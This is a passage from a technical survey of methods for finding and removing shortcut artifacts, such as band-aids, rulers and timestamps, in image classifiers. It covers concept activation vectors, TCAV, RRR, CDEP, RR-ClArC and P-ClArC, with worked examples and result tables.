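where $s$ is the artifact signal, 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if not, and $d$ is an independent disturbance, such as the darkness of the skin. The classifier can cancel the disturbance by subtracting $a_2$ from $a_1$, which leaves exactly $s$, so its direction is (1, −1). The Pattern-CAV is (1, 0), because the artifact raises the mean of $a_1$ by 1 and doesn't affect $a_2$. The table gives the scores of four images along each direction.

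| Image | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Score along (1, −1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact, $d = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Artifact, $d = 3$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No artifact, $d = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No artifact, $d = 3$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier direction detects the artifact perfectly, but the pattern direction ranks an image without the artifact above one that has it, because the disturbance counts toward the score.

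For removal, (1, 0) is the better direction instead, because pasting the artifact into an image changes the activations by (1, 0). Deleting the component along (1, 0) leaves only $a_2 = d$, which does not depend on the artifact. Deleting the component along (1, −1) leaves $s/2 + d$ in both activations, so both now depend on the artifact. A head that adds the two activations would respond to it as strongly as before. A penalty on sensitivity along (1, −1) would not help either, because that head's sensitivity in this direction is already zero.

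The classifier's direction usually lies between (1, 0) and (1, −1). If $d$ has variance $v$ and each activation also has its own independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best second weight is $-v/(v+\sigma^2)$. This weight is −0.5 when the two variances are equal and approaches 0 as the independent noise grows. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and SVMs can produce such a tilted direction instead of the true one. They also show that the scale of the activations matters. If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, its entry in the Pattern-CAV also becomes 1,000 times larger, but its weight in an unpenalized logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller.

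### How well the directions match the artifact

When researchers plant the artifact themselves, they can measure its true direction by subtracting an image's activations without the artifact from its activations with it. The CAV's *alignment* is the cosine similarity between this difference and the CAV, averaged over many images.

Pahde and colleagues measured alignment in VGG16 on three datasets: skin images with planted timestamps, hand X-rays with increased brightness, and computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers, the Pattern-CAV was better aligned, but the SVM was better at separating images with the artifact from those without it. Rescaling the activations beforehand improved the classifiers' alignment, but not to the level of the Pattern-CAV. In the CAVs for the timestamp, the neurons with the largest entries in the Pattern-CAV responded to timestamps, while some of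 those with the largest entries in the SVM's CAV responded to unrelated features.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compared each CAV with the average change in VGG16's activations across all images when the shortcut was inserted. Alignment was above 90% for the covariance-based direction and below 60% for directions from four kinds of linear classifier. Alignment with the changes in individual images was lower, partly because some insertions, such as a black timestamp on a dark background, barely affect the activations.

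Better alignment should lead to better repairs. Pahde and colleagues tested this with RR-ClArC, a penalty method that fine-tunes the network to be insensitive to changes along a CAV. The table shows accuracy on biased test images, with accuracy on clean images in parentheses.

| Network and planted artifact | No correction | SVM | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 (0.82) | 0.36 (0.81) | 0.69 (0.80) |
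| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 (0.78) | 0.70 (0.69) | 0.75 (0.78) |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 (0.84) | 0.59 (0.82) | 0.73 (0.76) |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 (0.76) | 0.73 (0.74) | 0.67 (0.75) |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 (0.87) | 0.54 (0.87) | 0.61 (0.86) |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 (0.79) | 0.50 (0.79) | 0.61 (0.74) |

The Pattern-CAV gave higher biased accuracy than the SVM in five of the six cases, by as much as 33 points, but in two of those five its clean accuracy was at least 5 points lower. The one case without a gain in biased accuracy was ResNet18 with brightness, where the researchers suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the artifact's direction. For real band-aids, the choice of CAV made little difference to accuracy in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, which had relied on them only slightly. The evidence for the Pattern-CAV is therefore strongest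 for planted artifacts, where the true direction is also easiest to check.

### Finding the other images that contain the artifact

A CAV also gives every image a score,

$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x),$$

which tends to be higher if the artifact is present. In their study of medical classifiers, Pahde and colleagues use this score to complete the labels in rounds:

1. Label the images from the initial search as containing the artifact and all others as clean.
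2. Fit a CAV to these labels.
3. Score the images currently labeled clean.
4. Have a person inspect the highest-scoring ones and correct their labels.
5. Fit the CAV again, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

This task requires detection, so the researchers used SVMs. The highest-scoring "clean" images included rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed, and in one case a barely visible trace of ink. The procedure only inspects images labeled clean, so it adds missing labels but doesn't correct images wrongly labeled as containing the artifact. The results also depend on the initial examples. If these all show blue band-aids, images with orange ones may get low scores and never reach the person inspecting them.

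A variant uses relevances for a particular class instead of activations to fit the direction and score the images. This helps when the same feature is an artifact for one class and valid evidence for another.

The study used AUROC and average precision to measure how well the scores rank unseen test images. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the artifact scores higher than a random image without it. Average precision depends on how many clean images an annotator would see while working down the ranking. At each image with the artifact, the annotator would calculate the share of images seen so far that contain it, and average precision is the mean of these shares. The two measures can differ greatly for rare artifacts. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a ruler, and 20 clean images rank above all 10 while the other clean images rank below them, AUROC is 0.98 but average precision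 is only 0.21.

The table gives the average precision for CAVs and, after the slash, for the best single neuron. The researchers chose that neuron on separate validation images. The activations come from the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the last stage of ResNet50 and the last layer of ViT-B/16.

| Artifact | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 0.98 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.08 |
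| Ruler | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.88 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.24 |
| Pacemaker | 0.82 / 0.41 | 0.77 / 0.95 | 0.47 / 0.15 |
| Black circle (planted) | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.54 | 0.83 / 0.50 |
| Timestamp (planted) | 0.43 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Brightness (planted) | 1.00 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.77 |

CAVs did better than single neurons in 16 of the 18 comparisons. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and several neurons may together represent one artifact. The gap was widest in the Vision Transformer, where the best neuron was nearly useless for finding band-aids but a combination of neurons found almost all of them. The two exceptions were timestamps in VGG16 and pacemakers in ResNet50. For timestamps, though, a CAV from the fourth convolutional layer reached 0.85, slightly better than any single neuron tested. For pacemakers, no CAV matched the best neuron.

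The transformer's CAV was also much worse at finding pacemakers than those of the convolutional networks. The choice of layer, rather than the architecture, may explain this. The study tested only the transformer's last layer, and in VGG16, average precision for pacemakers ranged from 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer to 0.87 at the tenth.

### From a direction to a pixel mask

Some repair methods require the location of the artifact in each image. LRP can provide it if it explains the CAV score instead of the class score. The score is a sum with one term per neuron, $a_i h_i$, so Pahde and colleagues set the relevance of each neuron at the chosen layer to

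$$R_i = a_i(x)\, h_i$$

and propagate it back to the pixels from there. The resulting heatmap can serve as a soft mask. To get a mask of ones and zeros, they apply Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best divides the pixel values into two groups.

The study checked the results against planted artifacts by measuring the share of the heatmap's relevance inside the true mask. It also measured the *intersection over union* (IoU) of the thresholded mask and the true one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For timestamps, the highest relevance share was 0.53 in VGG16 and 0.74 in ResNet50, and the highest IoU was 0.60 in VGG16 and 0.68 in ResNet50. For the black circle, the highest relevance share was 0.50 in VGG16 and 0.55 in ResNet50, and IoU never exceeded 0.16.

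The IoU for the circle is low because the heatmaps trace only its border, while the true mask covers the whole area. If the border makes up 15% of the area, even a perfect trace of it has an IoU of 0.15. The networks seem to recognize the circle by its edge, which is plausible because the edge has strong contrast and the uniform black interior doesn't. A mask made from the heatmaps may therefore accurately show what the network responds to but be a poor outline of what a person would call the artifact. This matters if someone uses that mask to cut out the artifact and paste it into other images.

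The Vision Transformer's masks come from SHAP, so they can only follow the boundaries of preset regions, here groups of similar pixels. The researchers published examples of these masks but measured accuracy only for the convolutional networks.

A poorly aligned CAV can still produce a convincing heatmap. Dreyer and colleagues found that for three planted artifacts, all types of CAV highlighted the artifact about equally well, including the poorly aligned ones.

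### Measuring reliance with masks and CAVs

Researchers also use masks and CAVs to measure how much a network relies on the artifact before and after a repair. *Artifact relevance* is the share of a prediction's relevance that falls inside the artifact's mask, with relevance now computed from the class score. Lower is better, but zero is not always realistic, since an artifact that overlaps the lesion also covers valid evidence. The measure doesn't apply to a change in brightness.

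The other measures come from a technique called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Its basic quantity is the *sensitivity* of a class score to a small step along the CAV:

$$S(x) = \nabla_a \tilde f\big(a(x)\big) \cdot h.$$

The head $\tilde f = 2a_1 + 0.5a_2$, whose first input responds to band-aids, has a sensitivity of 2 along a CAV of (1, 0). The *TCAV score* is the share of images with the artifact for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score near 1 means that the artifact nearly always pushes the class score up, near 0 that it nearly always pushes it down, and 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. Papers often report the distance from 0.5,

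$$\Delta\mathrm{TCAV} = |\mathrm{TCAV} - 0.5|,$$

which ranges from 0 for no consistent effect to 0.5 for the same direction of effect in every image.

Dreyer and colleagues note that the TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity. A network with a sensitivity of 0.001 in every image gets the worst possible ΔTCAV, 0.5, although the artifact hardly affects it, while one with a sensitivity of +5 in half the images and −5 in the other half gets a perfect 0. It therefore helps to report the sensitivity as well, as Pahde and colleagues do for their transformers.

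All of these scores also depend on the CAV being correct. *Navigating Neural Space* demonstrates this with a linear model built to be insensitive to the artifact. The Pattern-CAV correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, while the SVM's result depended on the direction of the disturbance. The paper also tested networks trained on images of artificial birds in which one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, determined the class and all other parts were random. The networks had to use that part, so ΔTCAV should have been 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the Pattern-CAV gave exactly 0.5 and the classifier-based CAVs gave lower values. In ResNet18, every CAV gave 0.5.

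If researchers use the same misaligned CAV to repair and test a network, a network that has become insensitive along that CAV will pass the test even if it still responds to the artifact. *Navigating Neural Space* avoids this problem by testing the repaired networks with the measured difference in activations for each image, which requires an artifact that researchers can insert.

### Choosing a layer

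Early layers tend to represent simple features such as colors and edges, and later layers more abstract ones such as objects. This suggests fitting a brightness CAV at an early layer and a pacemaker CAV at a late one, but it is only a rough guide. In the medical study by Pahde and colleagues, CAVs detected brightness almost perfectly at every layer tested.

The best layer also depends on the task. For timestamps in VGG16, the fourth convolutional layer was the best of the four tested for finding images that contain a timestamp (average precision 0.85), but the worst for locating the timestamp within them, with 18% of the relevance inside the true mask. The tenth layer was the best for locating it, at 53%, but its average precision was 0.74. In ResNet50, the third stage scored highest on both measures.

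A straight boundary may not separate the images cleanly at any layer. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer in their experiments but say that how to choose the layer for a repair is an open question. In practice, the layer is another setting to choose using validation images, and this choice is unreliable when those images include only a few counterexamples.

### When the shortcut shares a direction with something else

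Even a carefully fitted CAV can overlap with the direction of another concept. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that separately fitted CAVs for such concepts point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. If a shortcut's CAV has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction of a core feature, deleting everything along the CAV shortens the core feature's signal by 20%.

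Their remedy is to fit all the CAVs together, with an added penalty on overlap:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, so $CC^\top$ contains their cosine similarities. The penalty is zero when all the CAVs are at right angles to each other. A larger $\alpha$ enforces this more strictly, but if $\alpha$ is too large, the CAVs no longer represent their concepts. A variant gives more weight to chosen pairs, such as a shortcut and the core feature it overlaps with most. In VGG16 and ResNet18, the CAVs were nearly at right angles within 300 rounds of training and still separated images with and without each concept about as well as before.

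This doesn't establish that the new directions are correct, because a direction can separate the images without matching the shortcut's true direction. In the example with two activations, (1, −1) separated the images perfectly but was the wrong direction to remove. If the CAVs overlap because beards and neckties appear in the same photographs, the original CAVs were inaccurate, and pulling them apart can correct them. But if the network uses some of the same activations for both, the true directions overlap, and a CAV forced to a right angle will miss part of the shortcut.

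## Removing the shortcut by fine-tuning with a penalty

A network has no reason to give up a shortcut as long as it lowers the training loss. Penalty methods change the loss. They start from the trained weights and continue training for a few more rounds, a step known as fine-tuning, with an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

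Fine-tuning minimizes the classification loss on the training images plus $\lambda$ times a penalty that grows with the network's sensitivity to the shortcut. If the images contain other evidence for the same labels, the network can lower this total by relying on that evidence instead of the shortcut. The main methods measure sensitivity either to the artifact's pixels, which requires a mask of the artifact, or along a concept activation vector (CAV).

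### Penalizing pixels inside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the pixel version, usually abbreviated RRR. A mask $M$ has the value 1 for every pixel that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, the penalty for an image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}}(x) = \sum_d \Big( M_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k(x) \Big)^2.$$

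Each masked pixel adds the square of the rate at which the log-probabilities change with that pixel, and pixels outside the mask add nothing.

One could instead reward large gradients on the lesion. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a network that is confident about an image should often have small gradients even on valid features, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked pixels because hand-drawn masks may be imprecise.

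Their main image test used handwritten digits with a small gray square in a random corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network labeled 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty applied inside the squares, it labeled roughly 96% of the test images correctly, matching the same architecture's accuracy on ordinary digits.

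The penalty can work when only some images have masks. In a set of tiny colored pictures that either of two rules could classify perfectly, the network always learned the same rule without masks. Adding masks to about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Fifty masks were enough when every training batch included some of the masked pictures.

Ross and colleagues also tried the method without any annotation. They marked the pixels with the largest gradients in one network, trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels, and repeated the process. An expert can then choose among networks that rely on different evidence. On the digits with gray squares, the second network already reached normal accuracy.

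Penalties for several artifacts can be added together. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues did this for the VGG16 they corrected in three rounds. The share of relevance on band-aids fell from 45.5% to 15.7% and on rulers from 24.2% to 8.5%, but on skin markers only from 18.4% to 14.6%. Even so, accuracy on images with a pasted artifact rose by only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the artifact.

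### Penalizing contributions instead of gradients

RRR takes a lot of computation because each training step computes the gradient of a gradient. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). As the image passes through the network, CDEP splits every layer's output into a part $\beta$ that comes from the masked pixels and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. The penalty is the distance between the final $\beta$ and a target value, which is zero for a shortcut. This requires only one ordinary forward and backward pass, and fine-tuning can skip the early layers.

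Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on VGG16 and the ISIC patches. They made the masks automatically by dividing each image into segments and selecting those whose color differed from typical Caucasian skin. This rule would need adjusting for darker skin. On test images without patches, AUROC was 0.87 without a penalty, 0.89 with CDEP and 0.75 with RRR. A network trained only on images without patches reached 0.88, so CDEP did about as well as discarding the affected images.

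The poor result for RRR may be partly due to the setup. Memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. *Reveal to Revise* found the opposite ranking for a line of text planted in skin images. In ResNet18, biased accuracy rose from 35.6% to 75.7% with RRR and to 59.4% with CDEP. In VGG16, it rose from 19.1% to 32.4% with RRR and not at all with CDEP. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned only the last fully connected layers and concluded that this was not enough for VGG16 to learn another strategy.

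### Penalizing sensitivity along a CAV

RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation) applies the same idea to the activations. Dreyer and colleagues introduced it in *From Hope to Safety*. For activations $a(x)$, a head $\tilde f$ and a CAV $h$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2.$$

This penalty is the square of the sensitivity used in TCAV. The layers up to the CAV's layer must stay frozen during fine-tuning, because otherwise the activations would change and the CAV would no longer point toward the shortcut.

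The earlier head $\tilde f = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2$ computes the score for "benign" from a band-aid activation $a_1$ and a lesion activation $a_2$, with weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0.5$. For a CAV of (1, 0), the sensitivity is 2 and the penalty is 4. We train it on one benign picture with activations (1, 4), using $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The score is 4, which gives a probability of 0.982 for "benign," so the classification loss alone would barely change the weights.

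| | Band-aid weight | Lesion weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| Change from the classification loss | +0.002 | +0.007 |
| Change from the penalty | −0.400 | 0.000 |
| **After the step** | **1.602** | **0.507** |

The penalty is now 1.602², or about 2.57, and pasting in a band-aid raises the score by 1.6 instead of 2. Without the penalty, the band-aid weight would have grown slightly. As the band-aid weight shrinks over further steps, the network's confidence on this picture falls, and the classification loss then raises the lesion weight faster. The band-aid weight approaches zero but doesn't reach it while band-aids still help on the training images, because the penalty's gradient shrinks with the weight. A larger $\lambda$ brings the weight closer to zero.

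RR-ClArC can penalize sensitivity even on pictures without a band-aid, whereas RRR cannot, because the mask is empty. Both penalties control only the response to small changes. Because a real network's head is not linear, a score that barely changes with a small step along the CAV may still change when a whole band-aid appears.

### Removing the shortcut for one class only

A timestamp in the corner of a photograph says nothing about whether the fish in it is a tench, but digits like those in a timestamp help to identify a digital clock. RR-ClArC can separate the two cases by choosing which class scores enter the gradient:

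$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a [m \cdot \tilde f(a(x))] \cdot h\big)^2.$$

The vector $m$ has one entry per class. Setting the entry for "tench" to 1 and all others to 0 penalizes the timestamp's influence on the tench score alone.

To remove the shortcut for all classes, Dreyer and colleagues randomly set each entry of $m$ to 1 or $-1$ for every image. If every entry were 1, opposite effects could cancel. Suppose the timestamp raises one score at a rate of 2 and lowers another at the same rate. With $m = (1, 1)$, the penalty is $(2 - 2)^2 = 0$, although the network relies on the timestamp for both classes. With random signs, the two entries differ half the time, and the penalty is then $(2 + 2)^2 = 16$. The average penalty is therefore 8, the sum of the two squared sensitivities. In their tests, random signs worked slightly better than setting every entry to 1.

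One experiment tested class-specific removal on networks that used a planted timestamp to recognize tench. It measured accuracy on the 20 ImageNet classes whose scores rose most when timestamps were inserted into images of all 1,000 classes. These included "digital clock," "web site" and "scoreboard." In VGG16, removing the timestamp direction for every class lowered accuracy on these 20 classes. RRR and RR-ClArC preserved that accuracy when they targeted only the tench score.

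### The original experiments

Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with RRR on VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, a smaller convolutional network, using four datasets:

- **Hand X-rays.** The networks sorted 12,611 X-rays into five age ranges. The researchers brightened 20% of the training images from one range.
- **Skin lesions.** The networks sorted 25,331 ISIC images into eight types of lesion. In 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images, the researchers overwrote the last two or three bits of each pixel value with a text message, a change that is hardly visible.
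- **ImageNet.** Half of the tench images had a timestamp. To strengthen the shortcut, the researchers also added timestamps to 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabeled those as tench, which makes this case partly a backdoor.
- **CelebA.** The networks decided whether a celebrity's hair was blond. Here the shortcut was real: collars mostly appeared in pictures of dark-haired men in suits, so a collar counted as evidence against blond hair.

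The researchers fine-tuned all networks for ten rounds, including the uncorrected ones. RR-ClArC used the covariance-based CAV at the last convolutional layer. RRR used exact masks for the planted artifacts and masks derived from CAV heatmaps for the collars. The table shows percent accuracy on biased test images, with accuracy on clean images in parentheses. For CelebA, the biased images are real photographs with collars.

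| Shortcut | Network | No correction | RRR | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, X-rays | VGG16 | 49.8 (78.8) | 49.8 (78.8) | 77.7 (78.8) |
| | ResNet18 | 46.3 (75.1) | 47.9 (74.5) | 74.2 (71.1) |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3 (78.2) | 49.6 (78.4) | 70.3 (77.6) |
| Hidden message, skin | VGG16 | 34.9 (76.2) | 42.8 (76.7) | 57.0 (74.3) |
| | ResNet18 | 56.8 (81.8) | 61.1 (78.7) | 71.2 (78.5) |
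| | EfficientNet-B0 | 62.9 (84.2) | 68.7 (83.1) | 75.6 (78.7) |
| Timestamp, ImageNet | VGG16 | 43.5 (68.7) | 49.6 (68.6) | 62.6 (68.5) |
| | ResNet18 | 52.9 (66.7) | 59.1 (66.4) | 64.0 (66.5) |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 53.2 (73.9) | 59.1 (73.9) | 70.8 (73.9) |
| Collar, CelebA | VGG16 | 82.8 (93.7) | 91.2 (93.7) | 92.6 (93.6) |
| | ResNet18 | 58.3 (96.8) | 74.7 (95.5) | 75.3 (95.8) |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 58.3 (96.6) | 75.6 (95.4) | 77.6 (92.0) |

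RR-ClArC had higher biased accuracy than RRR in all twelve cases. For collars, the only real shortcut, the difference was at most 2 points and within the margin of error. For timestamps, the difference was 5 to 13 points, even though RRR had perfect masks. RRR had lower biased accuracy on timestamps even in VGG16 and ResNet18, where its heatmaps showed less relevance on the timestamp than RR-ClArC's did.

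Clean accuracy fell by more than 3 points in four of the twelve cases. The largest drop was for EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions, from 84.2% to 78.7%. The researchers attribute such losses to collateral damage.

Low sensitivity along the CAV does not guarantee that the shortcut is fully removed either. In VGG16 on skin lesions, RR-ClArC reduced the average sensitivity by 97%, but biased accuracy was still 17 points below clean accuracy. The hidden message does not cover any part of the picture, so the gap probably remained because the network still responded to parts of the artifact that the CAV had missed.

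The direction of the CAV mattered more than several other design choices. Squaring the product of the gradient and the CAV, taking its absolute value, or using cosine similarity gave similar results. Replacing the class scores with log-probabilities, as in RRR, improved clean accuracy on the X-rays but did not remove the timestamp shortcut. In VGG16 with the planted artifacts, the covariance-based CAV again gave the highest biased accuracy.

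RR-ClArC is also faster than RRR. On VGG16, it took about 20% longer than fine-tuning without a penalty, while RRR took 73% longer. On EfficientNet-B0, RRR took between 4 and 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while RR-ClArC took at most about 1.5 times as long.

### What each method needs to know

RRR and CDEP require the location of the artifact in each image they penalize. RR-ClArC requires only a yes-or-no label for each image used to fit the CAV. A CAV heatmap can supply the masks for RRR and CDEP, as it did for the collars. They then require the same labels as RR-ClArC, but the heatmap adds another source of error.

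For a change in brightness or color, the mask has to cover the whole image, so RRR penalizes the lesion or the bones as much as the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues saw the corrected networks shift to scattered, arbitrary features. For VGG16 on the brightened X-rays, the best value of $\lambda$ on the validation images was 0.05, compared with 500,000 for the collars. This in effect switched off the penalty, and accuracy did not change. Pahde and colleagues left RRR out of their own brightness tests because they did not think the artifact could be localized. A CAV does not depend on location, so it avoids this problem.

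CDEP partly avoids the problem for color. Rieger and colleagues gave each class of handwritten digits its own color and inverted the colors in the test images. A single pixel carries color but no shape, so they penalized the contribution of randomly chosen single pixels but not of groups of pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while RRR stayed at 0.2%. An accuracy of 31.0% is well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below what a network can achieve on ordinary digits.

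### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The usual way to choose a setting like $\lambda$ is to pick the value with the highest accuracy on validation images, but this favors a $\lambda$ that is too small if those images contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the penalty term and the classification loss are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

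Someone who can insert the artifact into validation images can choose $\lambda$ by measuring biased accuracy directly. With real shortcuts, choosing both $\lambda$ and the layer depends on having enough counterexamples, as Delzer and Bender found.

The best value of $\lambda$ differs from one network to another. On the same X-rays, the best value for RR-ClArC was $10^8$ in VGG16 and $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ in EfficientNet-B0. The best value also depends on the scale of the CAV. A CAV one tenth as long makes the penalty one hundredth as large, so $\lambda$ has to be 100 times larger to compensate.

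As $\lambda$ grows, biased accuracy rises to a peak and then falls. Dreyer and colleagues found that the relevance on the artifact was lowest near this peak. At larger $\lambda$, the heatmaps for the X-rays and skin images no longer made sense. With very strong penalties, accuracy also fell as fine-tuning continued.

In the extreme case, a network gives the same answer for every image, and its penalty is zero because it isn't sensitive to anything in the image. Rieger and colleagues saw this when they tested another gradient-based penalty on the colored digits. The network reached 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, only when the penalty had forced it into constant predictions. A low penalty is therefore evidence of a good repair only if accuracy has also held up.

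An inaccurate CAV makes over-correction more harmful. In the band-aid example, suppose the CAV is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), so it partly overlaps with the lesion activation. One step with the same settings now lowers the lesion weight from 0.5 to about 0.28. If $\lambda$ is so large that the classification loss has almost no effect, the weights end up near 0.48 for the band-aid and −0.64 for the lesion. The penalty is then zero, but the network still responds to band-aids, and lesion activation now lowers the score it should raise.

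### Letting a vision-language model draw the masks

Drawing masks takes up specialists' time. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, give this job to a large vision-language model, a general-purpose system that takes images and text and answers in text. The specialist only writes a short description of each class. The procedure then has five steps:

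1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts make for easy decisions.
2. Compute a heatmap for each image and divide its positive relevance into a few clusters by position.
3. Show the vision-language model the image, the clusters and the class description, and ask it to judge whether each cluster covers something relevant.
4. Have a language model convert the answer into a yes or no for each cluster.
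5. Combine the rejected clusters into a mask and fine-tune the classifier with RRR.

Koebler and colleagues tested this on ResNet50 with two medical datasets. In 1,000 knee X-rays, a letter marking the left or right knee appeared in 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In 3,600 skin images, band-aids appeared beside half of the benign lesions and only ten of the malignant ones. The first step worked well on the knees, where 56% of the selected images had a letter, compared with 25% of a random selection.

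The preprint of *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) reports group accuracies before and after the repair as percentages averaged over seven runs. It compares the method with three others that do not use explanations: training on groups of equal size, training a second time with extra weight on the first model's errors, and retraining only the last layer on balanced data.

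| Method | Knee, average | Knee, worst | Skin, average | Skin, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.8 | 3.0 | 74.0 | 23.0 |
| Vision-language masks with RRR | 59.5 | 19.1 | 74.9 | 44.6 |
| Equally large groups | 48.7 | 34.6 | 63.8 | 50.9 |
| Extra weight on errors | 56.9 | 4.7 | 72.4 | 31.0 |
| Last layer on balanced data | 57.1 | 2.6 | 68.7 | 17.7 |

The vision-language method was the only one to raise worst group accuracy on both datasets without lowering the average. Training on groups of equal size raised worst group accuracy further but lowered the average by about 10 points. None of the repaired knee classifiers would be usable. Even with the vision-language masks, the network did worse than guessing on its worst group, misclassifying four out of five images.

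The result depends on the vision-language model. Most of the work used GPT-4o, which correctly rejected 87% of the clusters that covered a letter on the knee X-rays, and worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points. GPT-5 rejected all of them, for a gain of 20 points, and GPT-4o mini rejected 42%, for a gain of 9. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, rejected 88%. These rejection rates don't count valid clusters that a model wrongly rejected.

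The gain also depends on how the method divides the image. When Koebler and colleagues used a standard segmentation model instead of clustering the relevance, the gain with GPT-4o fell from 16 to 11 points, because the letter often ended up in the same segment as part of the knee. In a survey, 18 people who had a background in data science and were familiar with medical imaging agreed with 88% of the model's choices of irrelevant clusters. The survey does not show whether physicians would agree.

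In the preprint, the instructions to the vision-language model also named adhesive bandages, or the letters R and L, as spurious features. The experiments therefore show that such a model can locate a known shortcut in hundreds of images, which saves a specialist from drawing masks. They don't test whether it would recognize a shortcut that the instructions didn't name.

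## Removing the shortcut by editing the network without retraining

Fine-tuning with a penalty requires training images, computation and a search for the right penalty strength. Other methods calculate a change to the activations or weights, usually with a formula, and apply it to the trained network without further training.

### Projecting out the artifact

Anders and colleagues introduced Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which changes an image's activations at a chosen layer during the forward pass. It sets their component along the artifact's CAV to the value typical of images without the artifact. The head then computes the scores from the changed activations.

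Let $a$ be the activations of an image, $h$ the CAV scaled to length 1, and $z$ the mean activations of images without the artifact. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, derive the edit as the smallest change that gives the image the same component along $h$ as $z$:

$$\min_{a'} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad h^\top(a' - z) = 0.$$

Moving the activations at right angles to $h$ would make the change larger without helping to meet the condition, so $a' = a - c\,h$ for some number $c$. Inserting this into the condition gives $c = h^\top(a - z)$, and therefore

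$$a' = a - h h^\top (a - z).$$

Suppose the first activation responds to band-aids and the second to the lesion. An image with a band-aid has $a = (3, 2)$, and the artifact-free mean is $z = (1, 2)$, so they differ by (2, 0). With the correct CAV, (1, 0), the edit gives (1, 2), which removes the band-aid signal and leaves the lesion activation unchanged. With a tilted CAV of (0.8, 0.6), the component to remove is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The edit subtracts 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.28, 0.96), which leaves (1.72, 1.04). About a third of the band-aid signal remains, and the lesion activation has fallen by almost half.

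The tilted CAV also damages images without a band-aid. If such an image has activations (1, 5), the edit changes them to (−0.44, 3.92). Even a correct CAV can cause this collateral damage. The edit gives every image the same component along $h$, so it is harmless only if artifact-free images don't differ in that component. If shiny skin also raises the first activation, the head can no longer use that activation to distinguish shiny skin from dull skin.

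For a linear head with weights $w$, the edit is equivalent to replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot h)h$. In the earlier example, this changes the band-aid weight from 2 to 0 and leaves the lesion weight at 0.5. P-ClArC removes all dependence on the component along $h$, while the RR-ClArC penalty only reduces the response to small changes in that component. However, fine-tuning can raise the lesion weight to compensate for the lost evidence, whereas P-ClArC cannot.

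To remove several artifacts at once, Bareeva and colleagues put their CAVs in the columns of a matrix $V$ and use

$$a' = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z).$$

The inverse in the middle prevents the edit from subtracting a shared component twice when the CAVs overlap.

### How much damage the projection does

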